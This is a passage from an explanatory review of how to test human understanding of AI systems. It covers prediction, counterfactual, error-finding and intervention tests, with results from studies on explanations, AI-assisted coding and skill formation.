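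*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared language models' written reasons with feature attributions, which pick out the parts of a text that most influenced an answer. Three models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. The only judge was a machine, which saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without an explanation.

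Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, and naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised it by 10 to 17. Reasons that the model wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points, and naming the most influential words added almost nothing. Having a language model rewrite the attributions as fluent prose raised accuracy by about 2 points, much less than a rigid template that quoted the whole sentence.

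One model's step-by-step reasoning also helped the judge predict the answers of the other two models. Llama-3's reasoning, for instance, added 24 points when the judge predicted Llama-3's own answers and 18.2 on average when it predicted the others'. Most of this large gain must therefore have come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the question, and only a smaller part from information about how Llama-3 behaves. An AI mediator that explains the subject well may likewise improve people's predictions without teaching them much about the system. Hong and Roth leave open how closely the judge's results match human understanding.

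### How the choice of altered cases moves the score

Hong and Roth designed their earlier experiment to show how much the questions matter. They used seven versions of each question, four made by different kinds of edit and three by language models that wrote follow-up questions freely. The table compares the students' accuracy with how often the explained model's answer changed across the whole collection of questions.

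| How the question changed | Model's answer changed | Students' accuracy without explanation | Students' accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity word ("all" to "some") | 39.7% | 82% | 84% |
| Synonym or broader term | 40.1% | 76% | 80% |
| Background facts added | 34.9% | 76% | 82% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 51.7% | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 46% | 47% |
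| Assumption reversed | 53.4% | 36% | 40% |

Students did well where the model usually kept its answer, and badly where it changed its answer about half the time. Someone who always predicts that the answer will stay the same would be right about 65 per cent of the time for added facts and 47 per cent for reversed assumptions. With the same students and system, a study with only the first three kinds of question would have reported 78 per cent accuracy without explanations, and a study with only reversed assumptions would have reported 36 per cent.

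The score of 36 per cent is worse than guessing. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to write reversed questions whose true answers would flip, and the instructions to students suggested that opposite conditions might lead to opposite answers. Students may have expected the model to reverse its answers more often than it did. The same problem is common in prediction tests, where people tend to give the answer they think is right.

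Balancing changed and unchanged outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, removes the reward for always predicting no change. It does not ensure that the changes are sensible. Mayne and colleagues point out several ways in which they can go wrong:

- Random edits can produce cases that make no sense, such as a patient with medically inconsistent records.
- A change that is too large tests general knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The altered question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the reader has to know what the model believes about dollar bills.
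- Changing only one fact at a time misses how facts combine. For the invented lender, nobody would have to show that they know how much extra income makes up for a missed payment.

Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by using real records as the altered cases, choosing ones that differed from the original in at most two facts. Their 7,000 pairs covered subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Cases chosen this way are realistic, but real records may contain few of the rare combinations of facts on which a wrong rule fails. Examiners testing a public system could add such cases and report the scores on them separately.

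A language model, unlike a fixed formula such as the lender's, can also give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore not treat a single run as definitive evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. A single run is not a definitive answer key for a counterfactual test either. If a model gives its usual answer nine times out of ten, someone who always knows the usual answer will still score only about 90 per cent. Worse, an answer that changes between the original and the altered case may have changed by chance. Running each case several times would show how often the model's answers vary.

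### Finding a change that works

*Rules or Weights?* tested people first on predicting an AI's verdicts, then on finding for themselves a change that would flip a verdict. It reports results from 340 online participants, after the researchers excluded 300 others who failed questions about the display. Each participant predicted the AI's verdict on 40 wines or mushrooms and saw the correct verdict after each one. For another 40, they had to flip the verdict by changing one of six facts, such as the alcohol content.

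Some participants learned from a table of weights, some from a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no rules that leads to a verdict), and some from a mixture of both. Each person did some trials with the display in view and some from memory.

People who learned from the tree predicted 74.8 per cent of the wine verdicts correctly with the tree in view and 63.9 per cent without it. But when they had to change a wine's verdict, they succeeded only 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 43.6 per cent for people who had learned from the weights. On the mushroom data, the displays did not significantly affect how often people could change the verdict. Overall, participants were less accurate at finding a change than at predicting, but the scores are not directly comparable because guessing gives 50 per cent only on the prediction test.

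An earlier part of the study, in which 24 students thought aloud, suggests why finding a change is harder. People could predict with the weights by multiplying each fact by its weight and checking whether the total was above or below zero, but to change a verdict they had to work backwards. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for the mushroom's height, and worked out that the height had to fall by a little over 3 (290 ÷ 90 ≈ 3.2). Few could do this without the weights in front of them. Some avoided the effort by repeating an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case. A model the researchers fitted to the main experiment suggests that people who had learned from the tree repeated earlier changes in about 43 per cent of trials, and that this was the least successful strategy.

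The low scores are partly due to the explanations. The tree and the weights were simplified copies of the AI, and the researchers chose cases so that each copy agreed with it 90 per cent of the time. Someone who changed a wine just enough to cross a threshold in the tree might have changed the copy's verdict without changing the AI's. People who learned from the tree tended to make smaller changes, and in the fitted model larger changes succeeded more often. Before examiners blame people for a failed change, they should check whether a perfect reader of the explanation would have made a successful one.

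### A European right to an explanation

Counterfactual information has also entered the law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what a company must tell someone about an automated credit assessment. According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of a poor credit rating that Dun & Bradstreet had produced automatically. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

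According to the Society for Computers and Law's report *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Mondaq's legal commentary *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

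The Court thus treats counterfactual information as one suitable way to explain a credit score but does not require it in every case. Its requirements apply only to the information that the company provides, so a company could comply with the ruling without testing whether the customer has understood it.

Giving people a counterfactual also differs from testing whether they can work one out. Suppose the invented lender tells a refused applicant, who earns 30,000 and has one missed payment, that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000. If an examiner then asks whether she would have been approved with that income, she only has to repeat what she read. A better question is whether the lender would have approved her at her present income if she had not missed the payment. It would have, because her score would rise from 3 to 6, but the lender's explanation doesn't include this.

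## Finding the system's errors

Someone can know what a system will do in a case, and how a change would alter its output, yet still accept its mistakes as correct. An error-finding test measures whether they can identify those mistakes.

### Knowing the errors in advance

The examiner has to know where the errors are before the test begins. Researchers often plant them, for example by making small changes to working code or by generating data with a bias built in. They can also train a model on too little data and compare it with a better-trained one, or choose unusual cases that the system handles badly.

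An examiner could repeat the invented lender's software fault, which dropped a missed payment, in the records of ten applicants who each earn 30,000 pounds. The complete records would provide the answer key. Planting faults this way makes scoring easy, but the test then covers only cases where the system departs from the lender's own rule.

### Why counting the errors found is not enough

Suppose two auditors each check 100 of the lender's decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and both report 7 of the 10 errors. The suspicious auditor also reports 54 of the 90 correct decisions, while the selective auditor reports only 18. Both have found the same number of errors, but the lender has to reopen 61 files to check the suspicious auditor's reports and only 25 to check the selective auditor's.

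A fair score needs two rates:

H (hits) = wrong decisions reported ÷ all wrong decisions

F (false alarms) = correct decisions reported ÷ all correct decisions

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, which is positive for proportions above 0.5 and negative for those below. Both auditors have H = 0.70, and z(0.70) is about 0.524. The suspicious auditor has F = 0.60, so d' is 0.524 − 0.253, or about 0.27. The selective auditor has F = 0.20, so d' is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. A d' of 0 means the person reports correct and wrong decisions at the same rate, as someone picking files at random would.

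A second quantity, the criterion, measures how much evidence a person needs before reporting an error:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion is about −0.39 for the suspicious auditor and +0.16 for the selective one, and a negative value means that the person reports errors on little evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses both formulas to study when language models should act, notes that they assume equal variance, meaning that the evidence is equally spread out for real errors and for correct decisions. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) assesses explanations in recommender systems using a measure of sensitivity without that assumption. Someone who reports every decision, or none, has no d' unless the examiner adjusts the rates slightly, because z(0) and z(1) are not finite.

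An AI's advice can change the criterion while sensitivity stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were misleading. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One of these groups also saw an explanation, and another could explore alternative interpretations. A fourth group could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation, and a fifth had no help.

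Accuracy and sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations than in the group without help, so people with recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. When d' stays the same, a lower criterion produces both more hits and more false alarms, so counting only the themes people found could have made the recommendations seem to improve their performance. The participants were judging word sets, not looking for faults in the AI, but the same shift could occur in an audit.

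### Does seeing inside a model help?

An obvious way to help people find a model's mistakes is to show them how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and predicted prices, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

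For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high. Participants who noticed this should have given a much lower estimate than the model's.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model. But on the last flat, people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who had seen only predictions. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result. With only a prediction test, the simple formula would have looked like a success.

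The two later experiments suggest that information overload was the cause, with the formula drawing people's attention away from the flat itself. When people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw one in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that a flat had an unusual layout, the gap between the groups almost disappeared.

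These experiments judged whether people noticed errors by how far they moved from the model's price, but people could also move away out of general distrust. The ten ordinary flats provide a check for this, and on them people moved about as far from the clear two-fact model as from the hidden eight-fact one. The finding about large mistakes still depends on very few cases. The researchers invented the flat with three bathrooms, so it had no true price. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had seen a formula did not move significantly less from the model's price, although their estimates were worse. People who had no model estimated that flat's price better than those who had one.

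### A chat assistant against written guidance

An AI mediator could avoid the overload by answering only the questions that people ask. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, cite a finding by He and colleagues (2025) that people were more satisfied with a conversational assistant than with a static display, but they knew of no direct test of whether such an assistant helps people identify a model's errors.

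Their model predicted the number of bikes people would rent in an hour from facts such as the temperature, wind speed and time of day. The researchers trained it on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130. The model also made implausible predictions, such as more rentals in strong wind. Plots showed how each fact raised or lowered the prediction.

The 42 participants first practised on 16 cases, eight of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each one. One group could question a chat assistant built on an OpenAI language model, and the other could read fixed answers to common questions. The researchers then took away the feedback and both kinds of help. Participants predicted rentals for new cases and answered two sets of eight multiple-choice questions.

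One set of questions tested participants' understanding of how the model behaved. In the other, they had to choose the range of values, such as a band of wind speeds, in which the model went badly wrong. The correct answer was the range where the model differed most from a second model trained on all the data.

| Measure | Guessing | Chat assistant | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the model | 20% | 50% | 47% |
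| Identifying its errors | 17% | 34% | 31% |

Both groups did better than guessing, and the differences between them were small and not statistically significant (p = .63 and .55). On average, participants got between two and three of the eight error questions right, compared with about one expected from guessing.

Each multiple-choice question has a single correct range, so people cannot raise their score by reporting errors everywhere. However, people also learn from every question that there is an error to find, a hint they would not get in ordinary use.

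Participants' forecasts were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model's. They could therefore often improve on its predictions, even though most could not say where it went wrong. Kruschel and colleagues point out that participants may have used common sense about cycling or rules of thumb that happened to work, so their better forecasts are weak evidence that they understood the model.

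The experiment is a pilot for a larger study. The researchers doubt that more participants would change the result much, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the chat assistant, and many of them made little use of it. Every group had some assistance, so the results cannot show whether either kind of help taught people anything beyond what the plots and feedback taught them. Kruschel and colleagues also do not mention removing the plots before the test. If the plots stayed on the screen, the scores reflect more than retained understanding.

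### Faults in code that an AI wrote

Some people have an AI build part of a system and have to find its faults later. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academic staff and software developers. Each person wrote one short program unaided and another with a chat assistant, and for a third program read only the description. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, to calculate grades and to calculate invoices, and the researchers varied which task went with which condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code for a test.

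Once a program passed the researchers' checks, they planted four faults in it, such as a plus changed to a minus or a number shifted by one. They planted five in the program the participant had never seen, so participants could not work out how many to expect. Participants then had to mark the faults without running the code or using any other help.

| Code | Faults found | Share of markings that were wrong | Estimated time per fault |
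|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2.4% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the AI | 80.0% | 3.4% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87.2 seconds |

The estimated times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and in people's experience. All three differences in time were significant, but the evidence was much weaker for the difference between self-written and AI-produced code (p = .043) than for the difference between AI-produced and unseen code (p < .001). People took about 22 per cent less time per fault in code they had written themselves than in AI-produced code, with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 38 per cent. Oertel and colleagues did not test the shares of faults found for significance, so the 8.5-point gap in those shares between self-written and AI-produced code describes only this group.

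The share of markings that were wrong cannot be used as the false-alarm rate, F, which would be the share of fault-free places in the code that people marked. A program has no obvious number of such places. The wrong markings do show that people rarely marked at random, at least in code they had worked on.

Finding faults also depended partly on memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3 per cent of the faults they found in their own programs, compared with 34.3 per cent of those they found in programs made with the AI. A person who remembers typing a plus sign can spot a minus in its place without following the logic. People who copied more of the AI's code into their program, and more of the task description into their prompts, found faults more slowly.

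For programs this short, the AI still saved time. Participants spent about 14½ minutes writing with it and 24½ minutes without it. After writing with it, they took only half a minute longer to search for faults, but they also missed more of them. Oertel and colleagues leave open how the balance would change in larger systems. Other experiments on AI-generated code have used quizzes and further tasks instead of a search for faults, with mixed results.

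### Spotting bias with a dashboard

In the code experiment, nothing on the screen pointed to the faults, but many tools for checking automated systems do point to them, which changes what an error-finding test measures. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard, FairAware, to help people without technical training judge whether a job-matching system is fair. They tested it on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers.

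The system suggested vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates according to how well their skills matched. The researchers planted three biases in the candidates' records. Women had two fewer skills on average and were more likely to have an employment gap. Candidates aged 54 or over also had two fewer skills, and those who did not speak the local language were slightly less likely to have higher qualifications. The dashboard scored each group on four fairness measures and combined them into an overall score. One of the measures, the impact ratio, divides the rate at which a group receives suggestions by the rate for the most privileged group.

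Participants chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and had to name the group that suffered the most bias. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when they should have said "female". The remaining 14 were wrong: eight gave answers too vague to count, four named the wrong group, one named a fairness measure and one did not know.

This shows that most people could find the worst-off group once they had picked an attribute. Each person reported on only one attribute, so the task did not measure how many of the three planted biases they would have found. Nobody had to identify an attribute free of planted bias, so the task did not measure false alarms either.

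Verheyden and colleagues also built a test of how well people understood the dashboard, because they knew of no validated one for fairness measures. It had nine items worth 12.5 points:

- Two points were for facts. One multiple-choice question asked what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, which is that the disadvantaged group receives suggestions at 75 per cent of the privileged group's rate.
- Prediction questions carried 4.5 points. Participants had to say, for instance, what would happen to the overall score if one measure became much worse while the others stayed the same.
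- The other six points were for explanations in people's own words. The scoring guide gave half a point or a point for each correct idea, and most of these questions carried a penalty for wrong information.

Two researchers independently scored a tenth of the open answers and agreed well (a kappa of .728, where 1 is perfect agreement). Participants took the same test before and after using the dashboard for about 17 minutes. The median score rose from 39.6 to 43.2 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain.

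Before using the dashboard, 40 people chose the right meaning of the impact ratio from a list. When they then had to explain it in their own words, 18 got full marks and 16 got none, even though the multiple-choice question was still on the screen. A test with only multiple-choice questions would have made their understanding look much better.

Scores on this test did not predict who would name the right group. Time spent on the task was the best predictor, and those who succeeded were also somewhat younger. Verheyden and colleagues suggest that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so people can point to a bias without knowing what the measures mean or why the group does badly. Similarly, a tenant could correctly report a mistake that an AI mediator pointed out in her rent assessment without being able to judge whether the mediator was right.

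### Errors in reading the explanation

People can also go wrong when both the system and its explanation are sound, by reading something into the explanation that it does not contain. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. They used three explanations of one applicant's score of 31:

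- Bars showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the score.
- A list gave the smallest set of changes that would have led to a better outcome.
- Curves showed how the score would move if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, participants had to say which three facts had the biggest impact, whether a particular fact had helped or hurt, whether more of it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. No single explanation gave enough information to answer all four questions.

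People generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When an explanation did not contain the answer, they seldom said so and instead worked one out from their own assumptions. All nine participants assumed the shape of a curve showed how important the fact was. Seven assumed that the facts in the smallest set of changes must have mattered most. Four assumed the bars showed which way a fact should change, and one of them reasoned that the facts that had counted against the applicant must have been low and needed to rise. This reasoning can fail with the invented lender, because missed payments count against an applicant and more of them would make things worse.

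Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", meaning simplifications that people can interpret correctly only if they know details that the explanation hides. They then showed participants all three explanations together, which between them answered every question. Many people stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirmation or ignored them. Finally, participants asked a chat assistant questions. It replied with the appropriate kind of explanation, but participants often still misread the original one. One person still believed that the facts in the smallest set of changes were the important ones after reading an explanation that ranked the facts by importance.

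The researchers concluded that people also need to hear why their inference does not follow. They built a chat assistant, the Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer a person's question. If the explanation cannot, the assistant says why and shows one that can. They tested it with 316 people, each of whom saw either the bars or the curves. Some had only the explanation with a short note, some had a limited assistant that pointed out what the explanation could not show, and the rest had the full version.

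The researchers removed the assistant and then asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. Four could be answered from the explanation, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of those six that people recognised as unanswerable.

| Help before the test | Bars | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
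| Assistant that says what the explanation cannot show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Assistant that also supplies a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Every increase in the table was statistically significant. Someone who answered "cannot tell" to everything would get all six of these questions right, so the four answerable questions are needed as a check. Accuracy on those also rose, so the assistants had not simply made people doubt everything. With the bars, it rose from 67.6 per cent with the explanation only to 79.2 per cent with the limited assistant and 80.4 per cent with the full one. With the curves, it was 13.4 points higher with the full assistant than with the explanation only.

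The large experiment had no group whose assistant gave further explanations without correcting the misreading, so the evidence that more explanations alone do not reliably fix the mistake comes from the nine interviews. These can show how the mistake arises and persists, but not how often it happens. The groups with an assistant also spent five to six minutes longer on the study. The test covered the same kinds of misreading that the researchers had found in the interviews and built into the assistant's instructions, so a participant could have passed by remembering that the curves do not show importance. That knowledge is useful but may not help with an unfamiliar kind of explanation.

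Even with the full assistant, people failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions. This matters in practice because the researchers estimate that 77.5 per cent of the questions people put to the assistants went beyond what the on-screen explanation could answer. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanation to understand, although the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised had more than doubled.

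The same kind of question would work for the invented lender. Suppose an AI mediator tells a refused applicant only that a missed payment lowered her score, and the examiner asks whether she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed it. The right answer is that she cannot tell. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 6 and got the loan on an income of 30,000 pounds, but scored 4 and still been refused on 20,000.

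## Acting on the system, with and without the AI's help

A person who finds a fault in an automated system may still not know how to fix it. An intervention test checks whether they do by giving them a result to bring about.

Passing this test seems to be the strongest evidence of understanding, because guessing seldom works. People also do not have to put their reasoning into words, which helps those like the participants in the curve experiment who predicted well but could not name the AI's rule.

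The score should take into account the number of attempts, since someone with unlimited attempts can succeed by trial and error, and whether the change leaves the rest of the system working properly. Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant who earns 30,000 pounds because its records wrongly show a missed payment, and a clerk has to get her approved. Lowering the pass mark from 5 to 3 would get her approved, but the lender would then also approve everyone else who scores 3 or 4. Correcting her record would fix the error without affecting anyone else.

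Even a clear success in operating the system doesn't prove that a person understands it. They may have learned by practice which actions work without knowing why, or an AI may have done most of the task.

### Steering a sugar factory by practice

The psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent showed in 1984 that people can learn to control a system without getting better at answering questions about it. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, they had participants run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, participants chose how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and then saw how much sugar the factory had produced. Their goal was to reach an output of 9,000 tons and keep it there. A formula that they never saw determined the output:

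P = 2W − P₋₁ + e

P is the new output in thousands of tons, W is the number of workers in hundreds and P₋₁ is the previous output. The last term, e, is −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random.

The factory is hard to control because the right number of workers depends on the previous output. If the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, 900 workers would produce 12,000 tons, ignoring the random term (2 × 9 − 6 = 12). If the participant keeps 900 workers, output falls back to 6,000 tons on the next turn and continues to alternate between the two levels. To reach 9,000 tons from 6,000, the participant needs about 750 workers, then 900 to stay there.

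Across three experiments with the factory and a similar simulated system, practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it. Teaching them how the system worked improved their answers but not their control. Control did improve when people who had been taught also had to think aloud as they worked. Thinking aloud without the teaching improved neither their control nor their answers.

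A participant could control the factory without knowing the formula by remembering what worked. Output can take only about a dozen values, so they could learn which number of workers suits each one. An examiner could detect this by changing the target to, say, 5,000 tons. The remembered numbers would then be useless, but someone who knew the formula could work out new ones.

The results for teaching matter for AI mediators because mediators mostly help by explaining. A benefit claimant might learn from a mediator to answer questions about the rules correctly but be no better at choosing what to put in her next claim. In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, some people learned to change a model's verdicts without learning to predict them.

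### When an AI makes the changes

Software is a good place to study how much of the work the AI does, because an AI can now write a change to a program and tests can show whether the change works.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions inside a programmer's editor. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, the first without Copilot and the second with it. The researchers ran 13 automated tests on each feature. After each feature, the students also answered questions worth 15 points, some about how the application would behave without a particular piece of code.

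The students spent about 10½ minutes on the first part of the task with Copilot and 21 minutes without it. They passed an average of 7.2 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without. Their comprehension scores were 7.27 with Copilot and 7.86 without (p = .59). One student passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 points for comprehension. Another passed nine tests but got none of the four points for predicting the effect of removing code.

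The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain or loss in comprehension. The Copilot session always came second, so the students already knew the application. This should have raised their scores, although tiredness may have lowered them. In the Copilot session, the eight students with the higher comprehension scores went back from writing code to reading it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. This checking may have helped them understand, or students who understood more may have been more inclined to check.

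Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students about code from their own projects. The students built a website for a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group had a coding agent, an AI that edits the user's files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The study had no group without AI.

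The students did not know that they would later be asked questions about their code. They answered 12 questions and could see only the pieces of code quoted in them.

| What the question tested | Agent | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code | 70.1% | 79.3% | .035 |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours | 59.3% | 96.0% | < .001 |
| What a piece of your code is for | 63.0% | 86.0% | .004 |
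| What would happen if it were changed | 74.1% | 75.0% | .916 |

The agent group built better websites in less time but knew less about them. The two groups scored almost the same on the counterfactual questions, shown in the bottom row of the table. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves but not how its code works. If the second explanation is right, a study with only counterfactual questions would have missed the agent group's weaker understanding of the code.

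In the intervention test that followed, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own websites. Everyone had only the chatbot to work with. The researchers also checked that the old ways of winning still worked. The two groups did about equally well.

A statistical model suggests that two opposite effects cancelled out. The agent group started with better code, which added about 18 percentage points on this task, but their weaker comprehension took away about 20. These estimates are less certain than the overall result because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not assign comprehension. If they are roughly right, the agent group's better starting code hid a real loss of understanding in this test. Giving everyone the same program would remove that advantage, but the test would no longer be about people's own code.

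Among chatbot users, students who had scored higher on a quiz about web programming built better first websites. Agent users mostly built good ones whatever their score, so an employer or teacher who judged only the finished website could not have told the stronger programmers among them from the weaker ones.

Students' ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores, far more than self-ratings explained in the curve experiment. Agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

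### Learning something new with an AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much 52 developers learned about Trio, a package of ready-made code that lets a program run several operations at once. None had used Trio before, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half could use a chat assistant able to write complete solutions, and the other half had no AI. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

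The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average than the group without AI (p = .010), a difference of about 15 per cent of the total marks. It was not significantly faster, but all its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which may have been useful practice.

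The researchers left code-writing questions out of the quiz, so it measured retained understanding but did not test whether participants could intervene. Someone who did badly on it might still have been able to change a Trio program.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the tasks and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
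|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

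People in the top and fourth rows worked in much the same way, except that those in the top row then asked about the code they had received. Those in the top row scored more than twice as high on average. However, there were only two of them, and everyone chose their own way of working. Curious or more capable people may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports mixed results from other experiments. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. But across trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved performance while people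 had it and lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

These findings also come from comparing people who chose how to use the AI, so they fit the same explanation as the six styles but do not prove it.

### Separating the person's understanding from the AI's contribution

A two-by-two experiment can separate what people understand from what an AI contributes. Its four groups differ in whether people have the AI while they learn and whether they have it during the test.

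Suppose 400 people learn how the invented lender makes its decisions. Half can ask an AI mediator questions, and the other half study a written guide. Each person then has to advise 20 refused applicants on a change that would get them approved. In both halves, 100 people can use the mediator during the test and 100 cannot. The researchers assign everyone at random and get these invented results:

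| | Test with the mediator | Test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with the mediator | 85% | 45% |
| Learned from the guide | 80% | 60% |

A simple study might compare people who had the mediator throughout (85 per cent) with people who never had it (60 per cent), and report that it improved understanding by 25 points. The full table gives a different picture:

- The right-hand column measures retained understanding. People who learned with the mediator scored 15 points lower than people who learned from the guide.
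- The left-hand column measures what people and the mediator can do together. Here, learning with the mediator was worth 5 points, perhaps because people had learned how to question it.
- The drop across each row shows how much people relied on having the mediator at the test. It is 40 points for those who learned with it and 20 for those who learned from the guide.

Two further scores make the results easier to interpret. If people who have learned nothing about the lender score 30 per cent without the mediator, then both groups learned something, but those who used the guide gained twice as much (30 points instead of 15). If the mediator alone scores 80 per cent, then people who learned from the guide did no better with its help than it did alone, and those who learned with the mediator did 5 points better.

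The software studies each cover part of this design. Shen and Tamkin compared the two groups in the right-hand column, although the people without AI had the tasks' written instructions instead of a guide. Balepur and colleagues gave both groups the same limited chatbot for the intervention test, partly because a ban on AI would have been hard to enforce. Oertel and colleagues had participants search, without help, for faults in code they had produced with an AI. They also cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 developers, in which those who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it and struggled to apply what they had learned to something new. The top row of the invented table shows the same pattern.

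A test without AI is informative only if participants don't use it. In an early trial, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about 25 per cent did so despite a warning. They then moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings. An online questionnaire about an institution's rules would probably have the same problem, which would make people seem to retain more understanding than they do.

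### Showing people how they use the AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing how people use an AI changes what they learn. In the study, 704 people in the UK practised calculating with fractions. The AI assistant offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request. After ten practice problems, everyone took a test of six new problems without AI.

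One group practised without AI, and a second had an AI assistant. A third had the assistant and received feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to watch for in the next problems. It did not tell them how much help to ask for. A fourth group had the assistant and earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for guidance at most, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. A fifth group had both the feedback and the points.

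| Practice | Correct during practice | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 65% |
| AI | 77% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 79% | 67% |
| AI and points | 74% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 78% | 64% |

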